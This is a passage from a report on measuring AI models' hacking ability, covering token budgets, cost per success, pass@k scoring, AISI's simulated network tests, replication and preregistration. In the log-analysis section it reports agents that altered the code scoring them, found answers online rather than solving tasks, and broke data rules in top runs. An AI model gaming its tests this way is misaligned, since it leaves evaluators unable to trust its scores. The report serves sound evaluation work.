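The outside tests of the FreeBSD flaw provide little evidence about exploitation. Fort asked models to describe how an attack might work but did not run any of their ideas, and Vidoc Security did not attempt an exploit. Both acknowledge that Mythos Preview may have a real lead in exploitation.

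Epoch AI considered it unclear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding vulnerabilities. The best models already scored near the maximum on every suitable benchmark, so Epoch counted published vulnerabilities at 21 major organisations instead. The number of high or critical severity was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so the increase could reflect more searching as well as a better model. Separating the two effects would require giving an older model and Mythos Preview the same budget on the same code.

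Epoch AI suggests that the main gains in this area were probably fewer false positives and better judgement of severity. It also treats the curl result as a sign that earlier tools had already found everything Mythos Preview could have found in curl. One scan with an unknown budget is weak evidence for that, since another run might have found more. Epoch AI's summary also reports four false positives for curl, but Stenberg counted three false positives and one ordinary bug.

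In August, Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) reported an outside test of Mythos itself. The test used four codebases in which people had identified 144 real cases of one type of web flaw, which lets users open other people's records. Mythos found 20 of them (13.9%), and 80% of its reports were correct. Claude Opus 4.7 found 23.5%, and 80% of its reports were also correct.

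Because Semgrep knew how many flaws its reviewers had confirmed, it could measure how many of them Mythos missed, which nobody could do for the kernel or curl. The comparison between models is less reliable. Semgrep could run Mythos only inside Anthropic's security product, which looks for many types of flaw at once, and it scored those results by a different method. It also had no cost figure for Mythos, so the test does not answer Epoch AI's question about a fixed budget. Changing only the scaffold changed the share of flaws that another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found on the same benchmark by a factor of 6.5. That difference is larger than the gap between Mythos and any of the other models tested without Semgrep's scaffold.

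## How much budget a model gets: tests by the UK AI Security Institute and AI developers

Epoch AI couldn't tell how much of Mythos Preview's record came from a better model and how much from heavier spending. Budgets affect benchmark scores too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, studied this with Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability for AI developers. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models can make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators usually allow, so a test with an ordinary limit may badly understate what a model can do.

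### Raising the limit to 50 million tokens

Evaluators limit an agent's tokens, time, spending or turns (cycles of acting and reading the result) to keep tests affordable. According to AISI, these limits used to make little difference because most models soon stopped making progress. They lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes.

To see whether this was still true, AISI and Irregular each tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of their private security tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, AISI added a tool that compressed the history of a long run, and Irregular did something similar.

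Models succeeded more often with larger budgets, and newer models gained more than older ones. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase takes 4.6 doublings of the token budget, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. At the same pace, the model would need about 180 million tokens to reach 40%. The pattern must end at some point because a success rate can't exceed 100%, but evaluators can't find that point without testing beyond it.

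A single long run is not very expensive. At AISI's limit, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 on easier tasks to $20 on medium and most hard ones, with a few tasks approaching $100. Repetition makes testing expensive. At $10 a run, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $10,000 per model.

AISI warns that the results cover only security tasks, and that METR's work suggests the pattern may not hold for all software engineering. AISI also can't precisely separate the models' contribution from the scaffold's, although newer models gained more than older ones with the same type of scaffold. The samples were large enough to show that success rises with budget, but too small to estimate the rates precisely. Outsiders can't check how the two teams chose their tasks. A selection with many hard tasks would probably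 show larger gains from long runs than a more typical selection.

AISI found that raising the token limit also lengthened estimates of models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the task difficulty, measured by how long the task takes a human, at which its success rate drops below 50%.

### What each success costs

Irregular proposed a measure called cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Evaluators can calculate it for many budgets from one set of long runs if they record when each success occurred.

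Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at a task with a limit of 50 million tokens, and tokens cost 20 cents per million. Seven attempts succeed, after 4, 7, 8, 9, 15, 18 and 40 million tokens. Each successful attempt stops at that point, while each failure uses its whole budget. Lower limits would have given these results:

| Token limit per attempt | Successes in 20 attempts | Total cost | Cost per success |
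|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 0 | $8.00 | No successes |
| 5 million | 1 | $19.80 | $19.80 |
| 10 million | 4 | $37.60 | $9.40 |
| 20 million | 6 | $68.20 | $11.37 |
| 50 million | 7 | $150.20 | $21.46 |

With a limit of 10 million tokens, the four successes use 28 million and the 16 failures use 160 million. The total of 188 million tokens costs $37.60, or $9.40 per success.

The cost per success is high at small budgets because few attempts succeed before the budget runs out. It rises again at large budgets because the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their difficult tasks. AISI suggests that evaluators look for the budget with the lowest cost per success, where they can estimate a model's ability without overspending.

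The lowest point is a good guide to whether an attack is worth its price, but a poor guide to what the model can do. In the table, the cheapest limit gives a success rate of 20%, while the largest gives 35%. The gap can be much wider when success rises with the logarithm of the budget. Let T be the token budget, T₀ the budget at which successes begin, and b a number that sets how quickly they increase. Then

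success rate = b × ln(T / T₀).

If nearly all the money goes to attempts that use their full budget, cost per success is proportional to T divided by this rate. That ratio is lowest when ln(T / T₀) = 1, so T is about 2.7 times T₀. In AISI's example of 5% at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, successes begin at about 1 million tokens. The budget with the lowest cost per success is therefore about 3 million tokens, but the model succeeds only 8% of the time there, so an evaluator who tested only at that budget would miss most of what the model can do.

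Chance can also change which limit has the lowest cost. If the success at 9 million tokens in the table had come at 11 million instead, the lowest-cost limit would have been 20 million rather than 10 million. Picking the lowest cost from several limits also slightly understates the model's cost, so evaluators should choose the limit on one set of tasks and measure the cost on another.

Cost per success includes the money spent on failures, which reports often leave out. With the 10-million limit, the successful attempts in the example cost $1.40 each on average, about a seventh of the cost per success. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares only successful runs. It found that this newer OpenAI model's successful runs cost substantially less than those of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the same price per token. Without the cost of the failures, readers can't work out what an attacker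 would expect to pay.

### Choosing a limit before seeing the results

These findings create a problem for preregistration, in which evaluators normally fix the budget in advance. An evaluator could register a limit of 2 million tokens, follow the plan exactly and report the 5% success rate from AISI's example. The model would look far safer than it does at 50 million tokens, where its success rate is 30%. If a developer had promised to add safeguards if the success rate reached 20%, the model would cross that threshold at about 14 million tokens, well beyond the registered limit.

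Even a well-chosen limit can be too low for the next model. The evaluator needs some freedom to raise the limit, but not so much that it can keep extending one model's runs until it gets a result it likes.

A simple solution is to register a curve instead of a single budget. The plan would set a high maximum and list the smaller budgets at which the evaluator will report results, such as 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 million tokens. Readers could then see whether the success rate was still rising at the maximum. The smaller budgets need no extra runs, as in the cost table, but their results may differ from those of shorter tests. A model told it has 50 million tokens might explore more slowly than one told it has 2 million. The plan should therefore state what the evaluator will tell the model about its budget, and a few separate runs with small budgets could check whether this matters.

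Another option is to register a rule for extending the budget. For example, the evaluator could start with 10 million tokens and double the limit for every unfinished attempt until a doubling produces no new successes or the limit reaches a fixed maximum. The same rule would have to apply to every model in the comparison. Epoch AI applied similar reasoning when it collected results from AISI's simulated networks. It used only runs with 100 million tokens, except for the older GPT-4o, whose performance had levelled off well before its 10-million-token limit.

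An extension rule can end testing too early by chance. Suppose a model is still improving, and each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding during the next doubling. With 40 attempts, there is a 13% chance (0.95^40) that none will succeed, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the model had reached its limit. With 100 attempts, the chance is only 0.6%. The plan therefore needs enough attempts to make the rule reliable.

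The number of attempts also matters, because a plan that fixes only the total token budget lets a team choose how to divide it. In AISI's example, one attempt with 50 million tokens succeeds 30% of the time, while an attempt with 5 million would succeed about 12% of the time. If that 12% applied to every task and the attempts were independent, ten short attempts would find at least one solution over 70% of the time. But repeated 5-million-token attempts won't solve a task that always takes 20 million tokens.

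AISI also suggests estimating long-run performance from shorter, cheaper runs. The estimate would depend on the performance curve keeping its shape beyond the tested range, which is what evaluators want to find out. A few full-length runs would show whether the estimate was close.

### How developers count success

AISI asks evaluators to report their limits on tokens, turns, time and spending, and says that only some do so consistently. Evaluators also differ in how they turn repeated attempts into a score. Epoch AI listed the measures behind about fifteen security benchmarks in June 2026, including these:

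| Test | Organisation reporting the results | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles | AISI | Average success rate of single attempts |
| CVE-Bench, attacks on web applications | OpenAI | Average success rate of single attempts, on 34 of the 40 tasks |
| SCONE-Bench, theft from blockchain programs | Anthropic | Pass@8 |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | OpenAI | Pass@12, from 16 attempts |
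| Simulated networks | OpenAI | Pass@16 |
| Web exploits | XBOW, a security company | Odds of success |

OpenAI alone used three measures. Pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts, can be far higher than the average success rate. The table below converts a 10% average into each measure for two contrasting models.

| Measure | 10% chance on every task | Always solves a tenth of tasks |
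|---|---|---|
| Average of single attempts | 10% | 10% |
| Pass@8 | 57% | 10% |
| Pass@12 | 72% | 10% |
| Pass@16 | 81% | 10% |
| Odds of success | 1 to 9 | 1 to 9 |

Both kinds of measure are valid. An attacker who can try 16 times without being noticed may care most about pass@16, while one who gets a single chance cares about the average success rate. But readers can't convert one into the other without the results for each task. Reporting odds instead of percentages can also make progress look larger, since a rise from 50% to 80% is a fourfold increase in the odds.

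OpenAI's pass@12 is especially hard to interpret. Epoch AI quotes the company as saying it made 16 attempts ("rollouts") per puzzle and recorded pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts". If OpenAI used the standard estimator, one success in 16 attempts would count as 75%, because three-quarters of the possible groups of 12 include it. If OpenAI chose the best 12 attempts, one success would count as 100%, and the score would be equivalent to pass@16. The phrase could also mean that OpenAI ran several batches of 16 and kept the best, which would raise the score further.

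For the simulated networks, OpenAI reports only whether at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. A pass could mean anywhere from one success to 16, so readers can't tell how reliably a model can carry out an attack.

Irregular's report on GPT-6 Astra mixes two measures, the average success rate and the number of challenges solved at least once. On CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios, the model's average success rate was 59%, but it solved nine of the ten at least once. On a set of 22 shorter challenges, it solved 20 at least once. Its average success rate was 100% in two of the three categories of shorter challenges but only 52% in the third, which tests evading detection. Irregular helpfully gives both measures for CyScenarioBench but not the number of attempts or the budgets, although it had worked with AISI on the study that called for disclosing such limits.

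On Irregular's main test, which uses current software and hardware with no planted flaws, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The report doesn't say whether one success in several attempts was enough to count a challenge as solved. Irregular labeled the challenges by predicted difficulty, but the labels didn't match GPT-5.6 Sol's results. That model solved 14% of the "easy" challenges and 17% of the "hard" ones.

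CyScenarioBench shows that developers can use a common measure. Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that the average success rates from different companies could be compared with each other. By June, these rates included 29.2% for Mythos Preview, 36.7% for its successor Mythos 5, and zero for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark.

A result can be unusable if its average isn't reported. AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of its simulated industrial networks, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI had to leave this result out of its index because it scored the test by the average number of steps completed, which AISI hadn't given.

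### AISI's Zero Energy test

In AISI's simulated networks, called cyber ranges, a model has to break in and reach a goal without human help. AISI's earlier ranges contained a chain of vulnerabilities leading to the goal. In one of them, a 32-step attack called The Last Ones, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and an earlier version in 3 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. If the versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur 37% of the time. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit.

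AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. The range has stronger defences and no planted route to the goal. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the number of runs, and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the typical times and costs:

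| Model | Runs started | Runs completed | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 | 12 | 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12 | 11 | 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |

AISI disclosed that it excluded one GPT-6 Astra run because of an unrelated infrastructure fault, so readers can calculate the result with or without it. Without the run, the success rate is 100% (95% interval 72% to 100%). Counting it as a failure lowers the rate to 92% (95% interval 62% to nearly 100%). The exclusion barely affects the conclusion that the model could reliably solve this range.

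The five hours in Constantin's headline come from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical run took about three times as long and cost more than three times as much. Nobody could have known beforehand which run would be the fastest, as with the $50 run that found the OpenBSD bug.

The times and costs also show that a low limit could easily have hidden these abilities. With a 40-hour limit, GPT-6 Astra would have failed at least six of its 11 completed runs. A spending limit of $150 would have stopped at least half of both models' runs. In AISI's experiment with 50 million tokens, every run had cost less than $60.

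GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weaker evidence. Thesis9 reports AISI's caution that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Even 12 failures in a row would also be compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%.

A setup error also gave the models more access to the company's internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, though they still had no login credentials. AISI says this was similar to starting with a foothold inside the network. The results therefore don't show whether the models could have broken in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

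Other conditions limit how far the results apply to real attacks. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network or responding. The models also had no internet access, which may have made their task harder. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" on the models' abilities.

Cost per success can still show improvement after a model solves every run and its success rate can't rise any further. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was 61% lower than GPT-6 Astra's. But a few very expensive runs may barely change a median, so the mean cost would be more useful for estimating what an attacker would spend.

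AISI expects to test other companies' models on Zero Energy. If it corrects the setup error first, those models will be tested on a harder version than OpenAI's were. AISI would then need to rerun OpenAI's models on the corrected version or keep the original version for comparisons.

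## Repeating cyber tests across teams, scaffolds and runs

In mid-2025, the UK's AISI, the EU AI Office and a team from Australia ran the same hacking puzzles on the same two AI models to learn how test settings affect results, not to measure how capable the models were. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the settings and findings. Three teams rarely agree on one configuration for a cyber test, but the published results don't show how closely the teams' scores matched.

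### A shared baseline and four settings

The teams labelled the two openly released models E and F. They used two sets of puzzles, Cybench (40 professional-level tasks) and InterCode (79 easier ones), in which an agent must find a hidden string called a flag. The agreed baseline was a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and tools for running Bash and Python. The teams then changed one setting at a time.

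| Setting | Values tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.55, 0.85, 1.00, 1.15 | Model E did worse above 0.85, Model F changed little |
| Token limit | 5 million | Almost no extra successes |
| Prompt | Two versions that asked for more explicit reasoning | No significant effect |
| Tools | No Bash tool, or no Python tool | No significant effect |

Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts. Doubling the limit barely helped, because the model tended to get stuck repeating the same plan. Model F often stopped long before it reached the limit. The teams had run these tests by July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025), so the result may not apply to models released since. AISI later found that newer models gain much more from large token budgets.

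The tool test was mild because the teams removed the agent's direct access to Bash or Python but left both programs installed. The agents found simple workarounds, such as running Python through Bash. But on InterCode, losing the Python tool raised Model E's token use about 13-fold and Model F's about 120-fold, so the same change could have prevented many successes under a tighter token limit.

In the temperature test, the teams restricted Model F to its more likely next words but did not restrict Model E, so the same temperature allowed Model E more randomness. The detailed results show that Model E got worse at high temperatures, but the summary of key findings names Model F instead. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a web page about the project, repeats the error. A team that relied on either summary would try to replicate the wrong result.

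The teams still differed in which settings they changed, and the prompt tests used a temperature of 1.0, with their own baseline at that temperature. Most importantly, Seah and colleagues did not publish each team's scores separately, so readers could not tell if, for example, the UK team had solved 65% of InterCode at the baseline and the Australian team 55%.

### Separating task, setting and chance

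A simple average of all the runs would mix up three influences: some tasks are harder than others, some settings help, and any attempt can be lucky. Seah and colleagues separated them with a multilevel model, built with AISI's statistical software HiBayES. In simplified form, it estimates the chance p that an attempt succeeds from

ln(p / (1 − p)) = average + benchmark + task + model + temperature + tokens + tools + prompt.

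Each term on the right raises or lowers the odds of success, and the logarithm keeps p between 0 and 100%. The full version also lets temperature affect the two AI models differently. The statistical model accounts for chance in the number of successes, so it doesn't treat every difference between two tasks or settings as real. If p is 60%, for example, ten attempts will produce four or fewer successes about one time in six.

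"Multilevel" means tasks are grouped within benchmarks. The model treats tasks in the same group as related, so it pulls extreme results towards the group's average. For example, suppose InterCode tasks have an average success rate of 60%, and this average carries as much weight as ten attempts. If all ten attempts at one task succeed, its estimated success rate is 80%, because six expected successes and ten observed ones make 16 out of 20.

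The choice of benchmark affected success far more than any setting did. Temperature was the only setting with a significant effect, and only for Model E. Both new prompts lowered both models' average InterCode scores, by 1 to 6 percentage points. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals are wide, so the prompts may still have a modest effect.

Their chosen model also has no term for which team made each run. Because the teams changed different settings, a fault on one team's machines could be mistaken for the effect of a setting that team changed.

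### Why identical runs disagree

Models E and F attempted each of the 79 InterCode tasks ten times. Model F succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 45 tasks, and Model E did so for 39.

Small differences early in a run can change its outcome. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of the same coding agent at temperature 0 that began with the same 93 tokens. The agent then planned to "search for" a piece of code in one run and to "check" the source code in the other. In the first run, it looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

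Tasks with a middling chance of success cause most of the variation in a score. On a fixed set of T tasks, if task i succeeds with probability pᵢ and the tasks are independent, the standard deviation of a single run's score is

√(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / T.

A task adds the most to this sum when its chance of success is 50%, and nothing when it always succeeds or always fails. If Model F had a 50% chance of solving each of its 45 mixed tasks and was consistent on the rest, its InterCode score would have a standard deviation of about 4 points.

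The number of borderline tasks varies widely between tests. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated one coding agent's test five times and got mixed results on 16 of 32 test points. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer-use tasks five times each. It fully succeeded every time on 42 tasks, never on six, and sometimes on two. Its average score was 90.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Wiedmann and colleagues also found that configurations with higher scores varied less, so a test that needs many repeats today may need fewer once models score highly on it.

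In the most thorough study of identical runs, *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of an agent and a model 52 times each on the same task, which was to improve a program that predicts flight delays. Scores from a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. When they compared pairings using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that ranking the agents reliably would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

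Three attempts were still enough to get a better program by keeping the best one that followed the rules. Similarly, a few bug-finding runs can probably turn up useful bugs without showing which model is better at finding them.

### Two runs with similar counts but different bugs

A bug count can look stable even when the bugs themselves change. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, measured this in October on a real program that passes requests between apps and AI providers. They codenamed it Conduit because some of its flaws were unpatched.

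Galea Curmi and Wilde used DeepSec, an open-source scanner that picks out suspicious files, has an agent examine them, and then has the same model recheck the findings. They merged duplicate reports, had a different model review each new finding, and confirmed it by running a demonstration. They tested 24 combinations of a model and the software that ran it, running each combination twice, and confirmed 265 distinct vulnerabilities. The best combination found 160 of them over its two runs.

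They compared pairs of runs using the Jaccard index, which is the number of flaws both runs found divided by the number at least one found. The index is 1 when both runs find the same flaws. If one run finds flaws A, B, C and D and another finds C, D and E, they share two of five flaws, so the index is 0.4.

The model Composer-2.5 found 93 vulnerabilities in one run and 90 in the other, but only 63 appeared in both. The two runs found 120 different vulnerabilities between them, so the index was 63/120, or 0.53. Across all 24 combinations, the index ranged from 0.35 to 0.83.

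The index also shows how much a single run misses. Adding the two runs' counts includes every shared flaw twice, so the average run finds (1 + J)/2 of the combined list, where J is the index. For Composer-2.5, that is 76%. A single run's share of all findable flaws is lower, because a third run would probably find flaws that both of the first two missed. Assuming all flaws are equally easy to find, the overlap implies that repeated runs could eventually find about 133 flaws (93 × 90 / 63). This estimate is too low because some flaws are harder to find than others.

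Some repeated runs used different settings. Claude Opus 4.8 found 35 vulnerabilities in its first run, with reasoning set to "high", and 64 in its second, with reasoning set to "max". Without more runs, readers can't tell how much of the increase came from the setting.

### Whether extra context helps

Galea Curmi and Wilde also tested whether a model finds more flaws when given a map of how the code's functions connect and where outside data enters. They ran four models with a one-paragraph prompt, a detailed security prompt, and the detailed prompt plus the map. The table gives the average number of confirmed vulnerabilities over two runs.

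| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |

Galea Curmi and Wilde base their headline finding on a comparison of the first and last columns, which differ in both the prompt and the map. The number of vulnerabilities rose by 96% for Gemma, the weakest model, 38% for GLM-5.1 and 20% for Composer-2.5, but did not change for GPT-5.5. The researchers acknowledge that, compared with the detailed prompt alone, adding the map helped only Gemma.

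Even that second comparison is uncertain, because the results for the detailed prompt came from the earlier experiment with 24 combinations. In that experiment, Composer-2.5 and GLM-5.1 cost three to four times as much per run as they did with the map, and they may have done more work for reasons unrelated to the map.

Two repeats can establish little, because results varied widely between runs. In the first run, GLM-5.1 found 36 vulnerabilities with the short prompt and 29 with the detailed prompt and map. In the second, it found 25 with the short prompt and 55 with the extra material. With the extra material, GPT-5.5's count fell by ten in one run and rose by ten in the other. A team that made only one run could honestly have reported either that the extra material helped GLM-5.1 greatly or that it slightly hurt its results.

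Scaffolds also had large effects in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), a preregistered study of general tasks such as web research and reading files. The study tested five models with three scaffolds and three attempts per question. For Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, the best scaffold beat the worst by 28 points if attempts spoiled by a software defect were excluded, or by 14 points if they were counted as failures. Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less for stronger models, but the results went against this, so the DeepSec finding that only weaker models benefit from better scaffolds may not hold more widely. The paper's comparison is also confounded, because one scaffold had different tools from the other two. Starace disclosed this in the list of departures from the plan.

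### What outsiders can check when the target is secret

Galea Curmi and Wilde withheld Conduit's name, file paths and working attacks for the same reason that Anthropic withheld details of unpatched bugs. They released the scanner, the prompts and summary tables, so another team can run the same scaffold on a different program or repeat their smaller test on 21 public CyberGym benchmark tasks. In that test, each of the four models found one or two more flaws with the map, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

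Readers can also use the published counts for each run to check the arithmetic. The text gives GPT-5.5's two changes as −17 and +5, but the counts give −10 and +10, and only these match the reported average of zero. Public advisories credit one of the researchers with reporting flaws in two other projects, which is some evidence that the method finds real bugs.

Outsiders can't check whether the 265 flaws are real, or whether the researchers merged duplicate reports correctly. Merging errors could greatly change the overlap between runs. In the example with flaws A to E, if B and E were the same flaw described in different words, the two runs would share three of four flaws, and the index would rise from 0.4 to 0.75.

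An anonymous grid that numbers each flaw and shows which runs found it would let outsiders calculate the overlap between any two runs or models, and estimate how many runs it takes before new findings become rare. The grid would not reveal anything about the code.

### What the logs add

An agent's log records its instructions, its actions, its tools' output and how the test scored its answer. Without the log, readers often can't tell from the scores and settings why an agent failed. In the joint exercise, each model failed InterCode task 7 in all ten of its baseline attempts, so the task looked too hard for both. The logs showed that an agent had tried to download a file and the test machine couldn't find the website, although the file opened normally in a web browser. Another team with the same published settings but a working connection might get a different result and not know why.

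The instructions for task 79 named a file that didn't exist, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. An automatic scan also found internet problems in almost all of the roughly 40 harder InterCode tasks but in very few of the easier ones, so some tasks may have been hard mainly because of machine problems. A keyword search found signs of machine trouble in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. These shares are rough because one search term, "Timeout", could also match an agent's own slow command.

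Logs can also reveal scores that are too high. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, May 2026) gives examples of scores that were too high and others that were too low. In some hacking tests, agents found the flags in blog posts instead of solving the puzzles. In others, agents altered the code that scored them. By contrast, tool errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks in some evaluations, and a scoring bug lowered one model's result by 16%.

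A few rule-breaking runs can change which result ranks first. In the flight-delay study, only 10 of 312 runs broke the rules on using data, but those 10 included the seven highest-scoring runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found them by checking the program each agent delivered. Without that check, a team that kept only its best run would probably have published one that broke the rules.

Kirgis and colleagues also examined τ-Bench Airline, a customer-service test, and found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks, including database errors, unclear instructions and answers that contradicted the airline's own policy. Across 13 models, the average chance of succeeding in all five attempts was 20.8% on the full test and 40.0% without the faulty tasks. These figures imply a rate of 1.6% on the faulty tasks, so nearly all of the increase comes from dropping tasks that agents almost never passed consistently.

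They probably found errors that lowered scores more easily than errors that wrongly gave credit, because they began with tasks that nearly every agent had failed. They did check every faulty task by hand, and later learned that another group had already reported many of the same problems.

Kirgis and colleagues reject the objection that evaluators should build better tests instead of reading logs, because nobody can foresee every shortcut. The wrong file name in task 79 suggests that simple mistakes get through too. A more serious objection is that logs can run to millions of tokens, so evaluators need AI models to read them, and those models make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues recommend that people check a sample of the AI's labels, ideally from logs that the evaluators did not use when writing its instructions. Several members of the Kirgis team work for organisations that make log-analysis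 tools, which gives them an interest in the practice, but the team's examples come from many groups.

Publishing every log isn't always possible, because a bug-finding log may describe an unpatched flaw and public logs can leak test answers into the training data of future models. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details or giving access only to independent evaluators.

### How many runs and teams a replication needs

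The number of runs depends on the claim. To confirm that a reported bug is real, one other team needs to reproduce it once. To compare two configurations on the same tasks, each needs about

n = 16 × (σ / d)²

runs of the whole test, where σ is the standard deviation of a single run's score and d is the difference worth detecting. This gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, and it closely matches the figures that Bjarnason and colleagues calculated.

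| Difference to detect | Runs each, 500 coding tasks (σ = 1.5 points) | Runs each, 79 InterCode tasks (σ = 4.5 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1 | 4 |
| 5 points | 2 | 13 |
| 2 points | 9 | 81 |
| 1 point | 36 | 324 |

The InterCode column uses the variation that Seah and colleagues measured for Model E with one of the new prompts. A team that doesn't yet know σ needs at least five runs to estimate it even roughly. More runs can't make up for a small number of tasks, as with Heelan's single bug.

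More runs by one team also cannot reveal a fault in that team's set-up. Suppose scores vary with a standard deviation of 3 points between teams and 4.5 points between runs by the same team. If k teams make n runs each, the standard error of the overall average is √(3²/k + 4.5²/(kn)).

| Teams | Runs per team | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.3 points |
| 1 | 100 | 3.0 points |
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 points |
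| 3 | 10 | 1.9 points |

Nine runs split among three teams would therefore be more informative than 100 runs by one team. The 3-point figure is an assumption, because nobody has published the scores needed to measure how much cyber results vary between teams. If the true figure is much smaller, adding teams would help less.

When two teams get different results, a third helps to show which is unusual. A reasonable minimum for replicating a success rate is three teams with about ten runs each, and more runs if the claim depends on a gap of only a few points. The joint exercise had three teams and ten attempts per task, so publishing each team's baseline scores and logs would have brought it close to this standard.

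## A preregistration template for AI agents, applied to a bug-finding test

Repeating a test can show whether its result holds, but not which settings the first team tried and dropped. A plan filed in advance can record those settings if it has a field for them. Michelle Vaccaro, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposes a template for such plans in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*. Vaccaro wrote it for behavioural experiments, in which researchers give AI models the economic games, moral dilemmas and reasoning tasks that psychologists give to people. A cyber evaluator therefore has to adapt it.

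### Cheap runs and many choices

Vaccaro compares types of research by the cost of one more run and the number of defensible choices open to the researcher. Experiments on people leave many choices, but recruiting and paying participants makes each new version expensive. Ordinary machine learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their fixed questions and scoring rules leave fewer choices. Experiments with AI agents are cheap to rerun and leave many choices. A researcher can try another prompt in seconds for a few cents, and the published paper will not show that they did.

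Cyber tests fall between the last two. Many have fixed tasks and automatic scoring, but the evaluator still chooses the scaffold, prompts and budgets. A full test can cost thousands of dollars, but trying a dozen prompts once on each of five tasks would cost about $600 at $10 an attempt. With only five attempts per prompt, the best score may be due to chance.

To show how much such choices can matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the human tendency to make estimates closer to a number seen earlier. The test used every combination of nine models, three system prompts, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 specifications. Each produced an anchoring index, on which zero means no effect and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6. The results ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor,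 to above 1. A researcher could truthfully report human-like anchoring in three models from different companies, although most of the other specifications would have led to a different conclusion.

Vaccaro calls the demonstration illustrative, and some of the 2,430 results answer different questions. A model may really be swayed by one kind of anchor and not another, just as it may be better at finding memory errors than website flaws. The two outlier rules, however, process the same answers, so any gap between their results comes only from the researcher's choice of rule.

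### What the template asks for

The template starts with the technical set-up. Researchers give the exact model version, the sampling settings, the full text of every prompt, and the limits on tokens, time and retries. They also give the date of access if the model runs on a company's servers or, if it is downloadable, the exact file and any compression applied to it.

They then describe their pilot tests, including how many prompts they tried, which models they used and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. Vaccaro gives the example of a researcher who tries fifteen prompts before registering one. This may be good practice, but readers need to know about it because the researcher may have picked the prompt that gave the expected answer.

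For each analysis meant to test a hypothesis, the plan names the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting the result. If another AI model scores the answers, the plan fixes that model's version and prompt too. It also states how the researchers will treat refusals and garbled answers, because excluding them, retrying them or counting them as a separate category can give different scores.

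Researchers who want to show that a finding holds across several models or prompts must list all of them beforehand and report every result. They can still adapt the study partway through if the plan states the rule for doing so. In one of Vaccaro's examples, the researchers switch to harder questions if accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90%. In the last part of the template, researchers state which data and code they will share and confirm that data collection has not begun. They may depart from the plan if they disclose and justify the change.

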